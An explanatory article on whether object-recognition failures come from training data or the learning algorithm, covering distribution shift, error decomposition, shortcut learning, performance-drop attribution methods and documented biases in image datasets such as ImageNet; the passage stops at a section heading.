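# Data or algorithm: where the failures of machine-learning object recognition come from

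## What does it mean to blame the data or the algorithm?

Object recognition is the branch of computer vision concerned with naming the things in a picture. Nearly all of today's recognition systems are neural networks, long chains of arithmetic with millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Engineers set these numbers by fitting them to example pictures instead of writing rules. Such networks warn drivers of pedestrians, read X-rays, match faces and screen bags for weapons. They also fail, sometimes on pictures that a child would get right. People variously blame the example pictures, the procedure that fitted the network to them, or the cameras and software around the network. Every prediction depends on all of these, so blaming one of them needs a careful definition.

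### How a recognition system learns

An image classifier receives a picture as a grid of numbers for brightness and colour, and returns a score for each label on a fixed list. It is trained on pictures that people have labelled. The network scores a batch of these pictures, and a loss function turns the mismatch with the human labels into one number, which is large when the correct labels got low scores. An optimiser then calculates which small change to each of the network's parameters would lower the loss, makes those changes and moves on to the next batch, usually going through the whole collection many times. The usual aim is the lowest average loss on the training data, an approach called empirical risk minimisation, or standard training for short.

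An object detector returns a rectangle, a label and a confidence score for each object it finds. Annotators draw the rectangles for the training pictures, and the loss penalizes misplaced rectangles as well as wrong labels. When the detector is in use, additional software discards every rectangle whose confidence score is below a threshold.

Engineers test either kind of system by holding back part of the collection and counting the errors on it. A detector's prediction usually counts as a hit if the overlap between its rectangle and the annotator's is at least half of the total area the two cover. The held-back pictures come from the same places and cameras as the rest, and the same annotators labelled them. A good score is therefore evidence that the system will do well on similar pictures, but only weak evidence that it will do well on others.

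Training data means the images and labels that a model learns from. The learning algorithm is everything that turns a fixed set of collected images into a model: the architecture (how the model's computations are arranged), the loss, the optimiser, the training schedule and data augmentation. Augmentation, which means flipping, cropping or recolouring images during training, is a borderline case because it changes what the model learns from. It counts as part of the algorithm because it doesn't require collecting new images. Images from an earlier round of training count as data, even if the engineers only downloaded the trained model and never saw those images.

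### Three kinds of shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the images a model was trained on and the images it is used on. The distribution is how often each kind of image occurs with each label, written P(x, y) for an image x and a label y. It can be factored as P(x) · P(y | x), how often an image occurs times how often that image has the label, or as P(y) · P(x | y), how often a label occurs times how often things with that label look like the image. Each of the three standard kinds of shift changes one of these factors.

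In covariate shift, the images change but the relation between image and label stays the same. A pedestrian detector trained on footage of sunny afternoons might be used at night in fog, where a person on foot should still be labeled a pedestrian. In label shift, the frequencies of the labels change but each class looks the same. Pneumonia might appear in one in ten X-rays in a hospital's training set and one in a hundred at a screening clinic. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, recommends describing diagnosis this way because diseases cause symptoms. In concept shift, the same image calls for a different label. Annotators in one city might label a person on an electric scooter a "pedestrian", while those in another city use "cyclist".

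These categories can overlap. According to the same chapter, label shift and covariate shift can both hold when the picture fully determines the label, as it nearly does for cats and dogs. Some shifts don't fit well into any of the three categories. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a classifier whose only labels are "ape" and "bear". A breed of ape missing from the training pictures may look unfamiliar, but "ape" is still the correct label. A meerkat is a worse problem because neither label is correct.

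Unlike the other kinds of shift, concept shift makes some error unavoidable, whatever the algorithm. *An Information-theoretic Approach to Distribution Shifts* (Federici, Tomioka and Forré, 2021) measures the total shift in bits and splits it into a part for the images and a part for the relation between image and label. A model's training error plus its error in use must be at least an amount proportional to the second part, the concept shift. A flexible model that fits its training data perfectly must therefore make errors in use. If the scooter rider is labelled a pedestrian in one setting and a cyclist in the other, no model can match both labels.

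### The error accounting

A system's error in use comes apart by simple subtraction:

error in use = error on the training distribution + gap caused by the shift

The first term is the error on fresh pictures of the same sort as the training pictures, which the held-back test estimates. Statisticians split it further:

error on the training distribution = unavoidable error + approximation error + estimation error + optimisation error

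Unavoidable error (Bayes error) is what even the best possible rule would get wrong because the picture does not determine the label. For example, a blurred shape at forty metres may be a child or a bin. Approximation error comes from restricting the search to one class of models, such as a particular network, when no setting of the network's parameters matches the best possible rule. Estimation error comes from fitting to a finite sample rather than the whole distribution. Optimisation error remains when the optimiser stops short of the best fit. *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (2019) credits Bottou and Bousquet (2008) with a clear statement of the division between approximation and estimation error, and *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (2026) still organises the theory around approximation, statistical and optimisation error.

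Estimation, approximation and optimisation error depend on one another, so the first cannot simply be blamed on the data and the other two on the algorithm. *Stochastic, Distributed and Federated Optimization for Machine Learning* (2017) explains that a larger class of models lowers approximation error but can raise estimation error through overfitting, while a larger dataset lowers estimation error but requires more computation to reach the same quality of optimisation. "Too little data" therefore always means too little for a particular algorithm. The classical trade-off is also a poor guide to very large networks. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) observes that for some architectures used in practice, the trade-off suggests, without proving, that learning should be impossible, yet these networks do learn.

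The gap is even harder to assign to the data or the algorithm. It equals the model's error in use minus its error on the training distribution, so it depends on the model, which the algorithm chose, as well as on the two sets of images. A shift in something the model ignores does not increase its error. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2022) point out in *Why did the Model Fail?* that some shifts even improve performance.

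### Cows on grass

A thought experiment makes this concrete. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, imagine a collection in which most cows stand in green pastures and most camels in deserts. A network trained on it fails on cows at the beach. It had reached a low training error by labelling green landscapes "cow" and beige ones "camel". (Researchers have found such reliance on backgrounds in real systems too.)

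Suppose that cows and camels are equally common, and that 95% of the training pictures show the animal on its usual ground, grass for cows and sand for camels. A rule that uses only the ground is 95% accurate. A rule that uses only the animal's shape is 93% accurate, because some animals are half hidden. A learner that minimizes training error and can use only one cue will therefore use the background. On new pictures where each animal is equally likely to be on grass or sand, its accuracy falls to 50%. In the accounting above, the background rule has 5% error on the training distribution and a gap of 45 points, while the shape rule has 7% error and no gap under the same shift.

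Changing either the data or the algorithm can fix this. A photographer can add pictures of cows on sand. The backgrounds don't need to be perfectly balanced, because once the share of pictures with the usual background drops below 93%, the shape rule has the lower training error and standard training selects it. Or an engineer can keep every picture and build a learner that prefers shape, which lowers the score on the held-back test by two points. Blame depends on what a person could have changed. People will blame whichever of the two they control, and they will have an experiment to support either answer.

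Jones and Glocker (2025) draw a less relative line in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*. They define dataset bias as whatever bias even a "perfect" model, one with no error on the biased training distribution, would reflect, and algorithmic bias as what imperfect models add. The cows fall on the data side of a line like this. If the learner can use both cues, and both are yes-or-no signals whose errors are unrelated, the background is right in 59% of the training cases where they disagree. The most accurate rule available therefore still follows the background, and fitting the training data better would not have helped.

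If shape were instead right every time, the most accurate rule would use shape alone. Standard training might still not find that rule, and the algorithm would then be to blame. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) built a small artificial version of this case in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*. Each example was a list of 300 numbers. One gave the label outright, one was a shortcut that agreed with the label 90% of the time and was ten times as large, and the other 298 were noise. A simple linear model trained on 1,000 such examples got all of them right, but it scored under 40% on test examples where the shortcut agreed with the label only 10% of the time. This happens because gradient training on the usual loss drifts towards the smallest weights that still clear a fixed safety margin on every example. A large shortcut needs only a small weight,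 and the model can memorise the hundred or so exceptions from their noise.

Puli and colleagues then changed only the loss, so that it pushed all examples towards the same margin. They proved that in this setting a linear rule with equal margins must rely only on the perfect cue, and modified losses of this type reduced reliance on shortcuts in several vision and language tasks. So a fault can belong to the algorithm in the stronger sense. The data still matter, though, because the proof that standard training goes wrong covers only cases where the exceptions are few compared with the number of dimensions, and collecting more exceptions would repair the data.

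### Why some assumption is always at work

In the extreme version of the cow example, every cow stands on grass, every camel stands on sand, and every animal is in plain view. A rule based on shape and a rule based on background then both score 100%, and nothing in the pictures favours either. The algorithm's inductive bias, its preference among solutions that fit equally well, determines which rule it learns.

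Take any set of pictures outside the training set and consider every possible way of labelling them as cow or camel. All of these labellings are consistent with the training data, and any fixed set of predictions is right exactly half the time when averaged over them. An algorithm can beat guessing on new pictures only because some labellings are more likely than others and its built-in assumptions happen to fit the actual world. This is the "no free lunch" argument, which goes back to Wolpert and Macready in the 1990s.

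Without new labels, no algorithm can detect some kinds of distribution shift. 1Cademy's *Arbitrary Distribution Shift*, a study note on the same textbook, gives the example of a classifier of cats and dogs for which the pictures stay the same in use but every label flips. Federici and colleagues make a similar point about unfamiliar pictures. The training distribution gives no information about the labels of images that lie outside it, so any guarantee has to come from an inductive bias. This limits attempts at repair, according to Jones and Glocker, because opposing causal explanations can fit any training set equally well, and a correction that suits one makes predictions worse under the other.

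The data alone never fully explain a model's failure. Saying that the algorithm is biased doesn't either, because an algorithm with no bias would learn nothing. The right bias also depends on the task. An algorithm biased toward shape rather than color will do well at recognizing cows but badly at telling ripe tomatoes from green ones.

### Changing one thing at a time

If blame depends on what one could have changed, the natural test is to change it. A controlled comparison alters only the data or only the algorithm, trains again and measures the effect on the same test pictures. For the cows there are four combinations, with these accuracies on evenly mixed backgrounds:

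| | Original pictures | Rebalanced pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 50% | 93% |
| Learner that prefers shape | 93% | 93% |

New pictures alone add 43 points, a new algorithm alone adds 43 points, and the two together also add 43. Because the effects are not additive, there is no clear way to say what percentage of the failure was due to the data in this case. It is more useful to know how much a given change would improve accuracy if everything else stayed the same, and the comparison does show this. The comparison also needs a careful measure of success, because a change that raises accuracy everywhere differs from one that helps specifically on shifted images. Researchers use a measure called effective robustness to tell them apart.

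Changing only one thing at a time is hard. In *Dataset Interfaces*, Vendrow, Jain and colleagues (2023) tested how well a classifier trained on ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs, recognises plates on grass. They asked an image generator for such pictures, and the classifier got 2% of them right. But nearly all the generated plates were empty, while ImageNet's plates usually have food on them. When the researchers tuned the generator to produce plates like ImageNet's, accuracy was 90% without grass and 75% with it. When they asked for empty plates without mentioning grass, accuracy was 6%. Grass therefore lowered accuracy by 15 points, and the lack of food explained most of the remaining drop, so collecting pictures of plates on grass would not have addressed the main cause.

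Experiments on training can run into the same problem. A new dataset often differs from the old one in size, camera and label quality all at once, and a new algorithm often comes with a longer training schedule, so an improvement could have several causes.

### Dividing up a drop after the fact

Retraining is not always possible. A hospital that has bought a model can observe only that accuracy fell after installation. Statisticians have built methods for this situation that divide the drop in accuracy among kinds of data shift, using the finished model and samples of data from both training and use.

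Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, divide the drop in a model's performance between training and use into three parts. They train a second classifier to distinguish training examples from examples in use. The examples it cannot tell apart are common to both settings, and it makes sense to ask only of these whether the relation between input and label has changed. The first part is the change in error on these shared examples. The second comes from familiar examples that were always hard and have become more frequent. The third comes from examples that were rare or absent in training.

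Dividing a drop in accuracy by cause is useful because different causes call for different repairs. In tests on census records (tables, not images), Cai and colleagues trained a model to predict employment but deliberately withheld people's education from it. Its accuracy fell from 70% in West Virginia, where it was trained, to 61% in Maryland. The method attributed much of the drop to a changed relation between the inputs and employment, and restoring the education column raised accuracy in Maryland to 70%. A model trained only on people aged 25 and under scored 66% on the general population. The method attributed this loss mainly to unfamiliar examples, and adding samples from all ages raised accuracy to 73%. Where young people were merely overrepresented in the training set, changing the algorithm to weight the existing records differently compensated for the flaw in the data and raised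 accuracy from 69% to 80%.

Their test on images, which classified land use in satellite photographs, bears most on the question of blame. The training pictures were from before 2013 and the test pictures from 2016 onwards. They compared standard training with a method that forces the network's internal features to look alike for the earlier and later pictures. With standard training, most of the drop in accuracy came from a change in the features. With the other method, most of it came from a change in the relation between features and label, and accuracy on the later pictures was no better. The photographs were the same in both cases, so the training method had changed which of the two causes accounted for most of the loss.

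The 45-point drop in the cow example can accurately be described as either covariate shift or concept shift, depending on how we describe the pictures. If we describe each picture in full, the drop is all covariate shift, because cows on sand are more common than before but are still cows. If we describe each picture only by its background, the feature the model uses, the drop is all concept shift, because grass is as common as before but pictures with grass now show a cow half the time, down from 95%.

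Zhang and colleagues try to divide the blame more finely. They treat every mechanism that may have changed as a player in a cooperative game and use the Shapley value, a rule for sharing a joint result. The method switches the mechanisms one at a time from their state in training to their state in use, in every possible order, and assigns each its average effect. Applied to the four combinations of cow experiments, the rule would assign 21.5 points to the data and 21.5 to the algorithm. This split is fair by the rule's definition, but it doesn't help in deciding which repair to make.

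The method also requires a causal diagram, which specifies what causes what. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which a model predicts a quantity Y from a quantity X. In one version, Y causes X and the average of Y changes. In the other, X causes Y and the average of X changes. The model's error rises by the same amount in both, but it should be attributed to the change in Y in the first version and to the change in X in the second. Observational data cannot in general show which version is true, so a person has to supply the diagram. For Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from five hospitals, they assumed that the image causes the label, because pathologists label what they see. On that assumption, most of the lost accuracy between hospitals came from changes in the images.

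Later work has refined these tools, but they still depend on assumptions. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) adds statistical tests for subgroups with an unusually large drop in performance, which an average can hide. *ShapShift* (2026), in its review of the field, finds that existing methods either rely on assumptions about causes, the structure of the shift or domain knowledge, or divide the drop only coarsely. All of these methods divide a drop among kinds of shift, but only the controlled comparison shows whether a different dataset or algorithm would have prevented it.

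### Suspects outside the model

The sensor and the label scheme can also cause a recognition system to fail. Gordaliza, Molchanova and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts*, separated the two for a network that outlines multiple sclerosis lesions in brain scans, using 53 patients, four imaging centres and seven annotators. When they trained on one annotator's outlines and tested on another's, differences in annotation accounted for an average loss of 7.4% in the overlap score, and differences in the images for 1.6%. When they tested on a centre absent from training, the images accounted for 6.5% and annotation for 2.6%. The spread around each average was larger than the average itself, so the pattern is only suggestive. Still, the annotation results are a warning that some of what a test counts as the network's error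 is disagreement between specialists, which more scans will not resolve.

The decision threshold is easier to overlook. Suppose that a detector draws a correct rectangle around a pedestrian with a confidence of 0.45, but the car's software ignores everything under 0.5. The result is a missed detection. Lowering the threshold would be easier than collecting new photographs or changing the loss function, but it would also cause more false alarms, which are dangerous too if they make the car brake for shadows.

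Failures can also come from the surrounding software. An update that swaps a camera's red and blue channels would look much like a change in the world to anyone who saw only the incoming pictures. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, studied the same confusion in business records, using a model that predicts which customers of a music service will cancel. Recorded activity can fall because people listen less, or because a faulty join between two tables fills their counts with zeros. A standard method that assumes a real change in the customers estimated the model's score to within 0.01 when the customers had changed, but was off by 0.16 when the join had failed. A method built on the opposite assumption was off by 0.05 when the join had failed and by 0.41 when the customers had changed. Retraining may be the right response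 when customers listen less, but a failed join has to be repaired.

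## What flaws do image datasets have?

Teachers of machine learning often tell a story about a neural network that failed because of its training photographs. In one version, the US Army wanted a network that could spot camouflaged tanks. Researchers trained it on 50 photographs of tanks among trees and 50 of trees alone, and it then correctly classified all 100 photographs they had held back. When the Pentagon ran its own tests, the network did no better than guessing. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, so the network had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones. Testing it on the held-back photographs couldn't reveal this because they had the same flaw.

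The story of the tank-detecting neural network is probably untrue. In *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, the independent researcher Gwern Branwen collected versions going back to 1992, along with two related anecdotes from the 1960s, and found that they contradict each other. In some versions the network separates American tanks from Russian ones, or real tanks from plywood ones. Sometimes it learns to detect the clouds instead, and sometimes the angle of the shadows. In the version told by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, it learned a difference in how someone had developed two rolls of film. Branwen thinks the story probably began with a speculative question that the computer scientist Edward Fredkin asked about an early project at a conference in the 1960s. The researchers on that project had assembled their training pictures in a way that avoided the problem.

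A similar story, about a network that told wolves from dogs by the snow, does have a documented source, but the researchers trained the bad classifier on purpose to see whether people would notice. Branwen thinks that dataset bias is real, that the tank story exaggerates it, and that people should use real examples instead.

### Narrow pictures

*Dataset Issues in Object Recognition* (Ponce, Berg et al., 2006) criticised the public image datasets of the time for showing objects in too few ways. One contained cars seen from the side by a level camera. In Caltech-101, a dataset of 101 kinds of object that had become the standard way to compare algorithms, the object usually sat in the middle of the picture and filled most of it, with little behind it. Co-author Antonio Torralba showed this by averaging all the pictures of each class, pixel by pixel. A person could still recognise many of the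 classes from these averages, which would have been nearly uniform blurs if the objects had varied in position and pose.

A dataset with a narrow range of pictures causes two problems. An algorithm can exploit the restrictions and then fail where they don't hold, and the pictures can be too easy to distinguish a better algorithm from a worse one. The best scores on Caltech-101 rose from 17% in 2004 to about 60% in 2006, but the three leading methods worked in completely different ways, and Ponce and colleagues doubted that the rise by itself was evidence of better models of objects. A crude method that matched greyscale versions of whole pictures already scored 16%.

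They also reported an experiment on photographs of motorbikes, bicycles, cars and people from the 2005 PASCAL challenge, a European recognition contest. Annotators had marked where each object was, so the researchers could separate it from its background. A classifier given only the background could often identify the object's class, as long as the test pictures came from the same sources as the training pictures. On test pictures from new sources, its results for bicycles were close to guessing. The researchers then shuffled the backgrounds among the training pictures, and a classifier trained on these did as well on ordinary photographs as one trained on the originals. Training with no background, or with a monotonous one, gave worse results. For this algorithm, at least, variety in the training backgrounds mattered more than realism.

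### Guessing where a picture came from

In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, Torralba and Efros (2011) trained a simple classifier to name which of 12 well-known datasets a picture came from, using 1,000 pictures from each. The creators of most of these datasets wanted to sample the visual world as broadly as possible, so the task should have been very hard. The classifier was right 39% of the time on new pictures, compared with 8% for guessing, and its accuracy showed no sign of levelling off as the researchers added training data.

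Some differences between datasets are to be expected, since a collection of street scenes ought to differ from a collection of single objects. Torralba and Efros therefore cropped the cars from five datasets and tested whether a classifier could still tell which dataset each car came from. It was right 61% of the time, against 20% for guessing. Caltech-101 had mostly side views, ImageNet had many racing cars, and in LabelMe small objects often hid part of the car.

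Torralba and Efros ran a second experiment to test whether the differences that make datasets distinguishable also do harm. They trained the same kind of car classifier on each of six datasets, using the same number of examples each time, and tested each classifier on all six. They measured average precision, a score out of 100 that is high when the classifier ranks pictures with a car above pictures without one. The score averaged 53.4 on pictures from the dataset the classifier was trained on and 27.5 on pictures from the other datasets.

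This is close to a controlled comparison, because the algorithm and the number of examples stayed fixed. On ImageNet's test pictures, a classifier trained on ImageNet scored 57.4, while those trained on the other five datasets averaged 29.4. Classifiers' scores on their own dataset were a poor guide to their scores on others. Those trained on Caltech-101 fell from 96.9 on its own test pictures to 26.7 on other datasets, while those trained on PASCAL fell only from 35.2 to 32.6. When the task was to find people, classifiers trained on ImageNet did better on other datasets (33.9) than on ImageNet (20.7), because some of the other test sets were much easier. A change in score between two test sets therefore combines the effects of what the model learned and how hard the pictures are.

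Torralba and Efros suggested four causes of dataset bias, including selection, capture and label bias. Selection bias comes from which pictures the collectors choose, such as mostly street scenes or whatever a keyword search returns. Capture bias comes from how people take photographs. For example, Torralba and Efros noticed that almost every handle pointed right in an image search for "mug". Later test sets such as ObjectNet deliberately vary viewpoint and background. Label bias arises when annotators use different words for the same thing, such as "grass" and "lawn".

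The fourth, negative set bias, is a lack of variety in the pictures that do not show the object. Nearly all boats are on water, so a classifier can find boats by finding water, unless the training data also includes plenty of rivers and lakes without boats. Torralba and Efros tested for this bias by keeping each dataset's own cars but drawing the "not a car" examples from all six datasets. Scores fell by 16% to 20% for three of the datasets, which suggests that their detectors misclassified as cars some things those datasets did not contain. Scores did not fall for ImageNet, which has more varied negatives.

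They also estimated how useful examples from one dataset are for detecting objects in another. For detecting cars in PASCAL pictures, one LabelMe example was worth about a quarter of a PASCAL example. They calculated that modestly improving a detector trained with 1,250 PASCAL cars would take about 50,000 LabelMe cars.

Torralba and Efros found fault with both the data and the algorithms. They accepted that recognition algorithms might be learning too much about the dataset and too little about the object, and pointed out that people also learn to see in a limited environment yet cope outside it. But they argued that if the only cars in a dataset are racing cars seen from behind, no reasonable algorithm will apply the label to a family saloon seen from the side. An algorithm that did so would need information from elsewhere, such as earlier training on a broader collection of pictures, which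 is also data.

### The same game with a million pictures from each dataset

The classifiers of 2011 used image features that people had designed by hand. Neural networks that learn their own features soon replaced them, and datasets grew from thousands of pictures to hundreds of millions. In *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, Liu and He (2024) repeated the game of guessing which dataset a picture came from, using three large web collections, YFCC, CC and DataComp. A network trained on a million pictures from each identified the source of new pictures 84.7% of the time, compared with 33.3% for random guessing. A network with only 7,000 parameters reached 72.4%. Twenty machine-learning researchers tried the same task with unlimited access to labelled examples and averaged 45.4%.

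A network with millions of parameters can memorise pictures, so Liu and He ran a control. They drew three "pseudo-datasets" at random from a single collection, so there was no real difference between them. When the sets were small enough, the network could memorise which set each training picture belonged to, but its accuracy on new pictures stayed at about 33%. This rules out memorisation as an explanation for the 84.7%. The network must have found something that really differs among the three web collections, though the control can't show what.

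Liu and He thought that the datasets differ at least partly in what their pictures show. A network could still name a picture's dataset with accuracy well above chance after they added noise, blurred the pictures or changed the colours, which should have hidden traces of file compression. The features it learned from this task were also of some use for recognising objects. A simple classifier trained on the frozen features reached 34.8% accuracy on ImageNet's thousand classes, compared with 6.7% for a network with random parameters.

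Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, offer a more mundane explanation based on the original dimensions of the images. The collections contain different mixtures of large and small pictures, and resizing them all to 224 by 224 pixels before training leaves faint traces that depend on the original size. To test this explanation, they generated textures with no recognizable content and passed them to networks trained on the three collections. Of 1,000 textures made at 100 by 100 pixels, a size common in DataComp, the networks assigned between 746 and 831 to DataComp. At 640 by 640 pixels, a size common in CC, they assigned between 493 and 571 to CC.

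In another experiment, researchers shrank each picture, enlarged it again and subtracted one version from the other, leaving only the damage from resizing. Networks trained on these differences identified the source 88% to 89% of the time, slightly better than networks trained on the pictures themselves.

Saleknia and Sabokrou also measured the difference in content using DINOv2, a network that had learned to describe pictures without labels. They sorted its descriptions into three groups and checked how well the groups matched the three collections. The best match was 47%. The correctly grouped pictures had recognisable themes: people, clothes and indoor scenes in CC, product shots in DataComp, and landscapes and streets in YFCC.

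The difference in content probably lies between the two figures. The 84.7% is too high because it includes the effect of file size. The 47% may be too low, because two collections could contain kitchens, beaches and cars in very different proportions without falling into separate groups. Saleknia and Sabokrou tried up to ten groups with much the same result, but ten is still few for collections this broad. Liu and He also trained networks on one collection and measured the loss on another. The loss on each collection was lowest for the network trained on that collection, and training on an equal mixture of six gave the lowest average loss. File size might contribute to these results too.

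A trace like this can harm an object recogniser if it correlates with the label. File size in these collections indicates the website, which matters little for finding dogs. The danger is greater when one class comes from one camera or one session. In *Identifying bias in CNN image classification using image scrambling and transforms*, Erukude (2024) describes an earlier study in which researchers cut a small, apparently blank patch of background from every picture. A classifier given only these patches could identify the object in the rest of the picture more often than chance in every dataset they tried. The effect was strongest in collections photographed under controlled conditions. A network can score well on such a dataset without using the object, much as in the tank story.

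### Wrong and ambiguous labels

The labels also have flaws, many of which come from the way ImageNet collected them. Its creators gathered candidate pictures for each class from image search engines. They showed these to paid workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and asked them to select the pictures that matched the class. A picture entered the dataset if a convincing majority of workers selected it.

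ImageNet's workers confirmed a label that a search engine had suggested, rather than choosing the best one. For a photograph of a desk with a monitor, a keyboard and a mouse, a worker would accept any of the three labels. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2020) reports that more than a fifth of the pictures contained objects from more than one class. If the desk photograph's official label is "monitor" and the model answers "keyboard", the test counts an error, though most people would accept the answer.

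Other labels are plainly wrong. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) used trained models to flag suspicious labels in ten popular test sets and paid people to check them. They estimated that at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong on average, and at least 6% in the set used to test ImageNet models. On that estimate, a model that identified every picture correctly would score no more than 94%. Errors can also change which model looks best. Larger networks were better at reproducing the label errors, and smaller networks sometimes overtook them on the corrected test set.

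Wrong labels in the training data can change what a model learns. Scattered mistakes mostly act as noise, which more examples can average out, but systematic mistakes teach the model the wrong rule. In object detection, if an annotator overlooks a person, the detector is trained to treat that part of the picture as background, as happened with some pedestrians in a public driving dataset.

### Whose objects are in the pictures

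Selection bias in image datasets is partly geographic. Shankar, Halpern and colleagues (2017) found in *No Classification without Representation* that, as far as they could determine, about 45% of ImageNet's pictures came from the United States, 2.1% from India and 1% from China. Classifiers trained on another large collection, Open Images, recognised bridegrooms from the United States and Australia more consistently than bridegrooms from Ethiopia and Pakistan. Face datasets are similarly skewed towards lighter-skinned people.

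In *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?*, DeVries, Misra and colleagues (2019) measured the effect on commercial systems, using photographs of household items from homes of known income around the world. Accuracy was about 10 points lower for the poorest homes than for the richest, and 15 to 20 points lower in Somalia and Burkina Faso than in the United States. This is partly because the objects differ. Soap, for example, may be a bar in one country and a pump bottle in another. Surroundings also differ, as do the words people attach to their photographs, so collectors who search in English can miss photographs labelled in other languages.

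Those systems are long out of date, but better models still have the problem. Richards, Kirichenko and colleagues (2023), in *Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?*, tested nearly 100 models, including some trained on vast web collections. Every model's accuracy differed between regions by 7 to 20 points, and the gap was often wider for models with better scores on standard tests.

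Country counts for a whole dataset are a poor guide to any one class. In *ConceptScope*, Choi and Lim (2025) found that ImageNet's pictures of bridegrooms are skewed towards East Asian settings, despite the dataset's American majority overall, and that pictures of ice rinks in the datasets they examined are associated with New York City. Adding photographs from under-represented countries in bulk could leave imbalances like these in place.

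### When the test set is at fault

Correcting a test set changes a model's score but not its predictions, which change only if engineers correct the training data or the algorithm. This distinction is easy to miss when the evidence for a failure is a drop in score, as in the best-known attempt to rebuild ImageNet's test set.

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set, ImageNetV2, to find out whether a decade of models had learned to recognise objects or had merely adapted to one much-used test set. They followed the original collection process as closely as they could. They took new pictures from a similar period from Flickr, the photo-sharing site, and hired Mechanical Turk workers to check them with the original instructions. For each picture they recorded the selection frequency, the share of workers who agreed that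 it showed the class. They then chose 10,000 pictures whose selection frequencies matched those of the original test set.

All the models did worse on it, by 11 to 14 points for most. The best fell from 83% to 72%. Chance could not explain this, since a sample of 10,000 pictures pins the accuracy down to within about one point. Nor did adaptation to the old test set look likely. If researchers had tuned later models to its particular pictures, those models should have gained less on the new ones. Instead, the models kept almost the same order, and their scores lay close to a straight line:

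accuracy on new pictures = 1.11 × accuracy on old pictures − 20.2 points

For each point that models gained on the old test, they gained slightly more than a point on the new one. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new pictures must be slightly harder, despite their care. When they kept only the easiest candidate pictures, models scored almost as high as on the old test. They took this as evidence that models could not cope with even a small increase in difficulty.

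*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) traced much of the new pictures' extra difficulty to the way Recht and colleagues had matched selection frequencies. They had estimated each frequency from about ten workers, so every estimate included some chance error. A picture with an estimate of 75% probably has a lower true frequency if it comes from the unfiltered Flickr pool, where most pictures are poor examples of the class, and a higher one if it comes from ImageNet, which had already been filtered. Matching pictures by their estimates therefore tends to pair a Flickr picture with a better example from ImageNet.

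Engstrom and colleagues compare this to matching fair coins with two-headed ones. If you flip every coin ten times, a few of the fair coins will come up heads each time and seem to match the two-headed ones. You would have to flip them again to see the difference.

In a simplified model of the process, the new test set is a mixture of two parts. With *n* workers per picture, a share *n*/(*n* + *k*) has ImageNet's true selection frequencies, and the rest has those of the unfiltered pool. The constant *k* is larger when the true frequencies in the pool are closer together. With ten workers and *k* = 4, a value from one of the paper's illustrations, 29% of the new set would be no better than unfiltered pictures. Using more workers reduces this share but never eliminates it.

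Engstrom and colleagues then measured selection frequencies again, showing each picture to 40 new workers. The average was 85.2% for the original test set and 80.7% for ImageNetV2, although the new set had scored slightly higher in the first measurements. After correcting for the difference, they estimated that only 3.6 points (give or take 1.5) of an 11.7-point drop in accuracy remained unexplained. The correction relies on a statistical model of how workers answer, so the exact figure is uncertain. Still, around two thirds of the apparent failure came from how ImageNetV2 was built. The models did misclassify those pictures, but people were also less sure about them.

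Flawed tests can also make a model look better than it is, as the held-back photographs did in the tank story. When a test set shares a spurious cue with the training data, a higher score may only mean that the model uses the cue more efficiently.

### Tools for finding flaws

Looking for such cues by hand is slow. Erukude's thesis tries some simple checks for datasets without blank backgrounds. One is to cut each picture into tiles, shuffle them to break up the object, and see whether a network can still name the class. A high score is suspicious, though texture and colour survive shuffling and may be legitimate evidence. Erukude therefore also applies filters that help separate useful context from background noise.

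ConceptScope, the tool that found the bridegrooms, looks for recognisable content. CLIP, a network trained on pictures with captions, first produces a description of each part of a picture. A second network breaks each description into a sparse set of concepts, such as "sand" or "turtle shell". The tool then hides the area where a concept appears and measures how much worse the picture matches its class name. It also tests the picture with only that area kept. ConceptScope treats a concept as a possible bias if it matters little for recognising the class but appears unusually strongly in the class's pictures.

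ConceptScope showed that about 75% of ImageNet's pictures of leatherback turtles are on beaches and only 15% are underwater. It also found that pictures of necklaces often include mannequins. On NICO++, a benchmark with known biases, between 73% and 74% of the pictures it retrieved contained the right misleading attribute, compared with 60% to 67% for the best earlier method. It can only find concepts that CLIP represents, and CLIP learned from web pictures with biases of their own. The cutoff for "unusually strongly" is also relative to the other concepts in the same class, so the pictures have to be checked to confirm that a flagged concept is a fault.

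Choi and Lim checked whether the flagged concepts go along with errors. They divided ImageNet's test pictures by how clearly the object's own features appeared and how strongly its usual surroundings did, then ran 34 trained models on them. Accuracy was highest where both were strong, lower where the object was clear but its usual surroundings were weak, and lowest where both were weak. This fits the idea that the models rely on the surroundings, but a turtle underwater may also be blurred or far away, which could also lower accuracy. Separating the two explanations would require a model trained on different pictures.

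## Does better data fix failures when the algorithm stays the same?

Since 2020, several groups have trained the same algorithm on different image datasets, and their results are the strongest evidence that the failures come from the data. Several of these groups judge models by effective robustness, because accuracy alone on shifted images can be misleading.

### Robustness beyond accuracy

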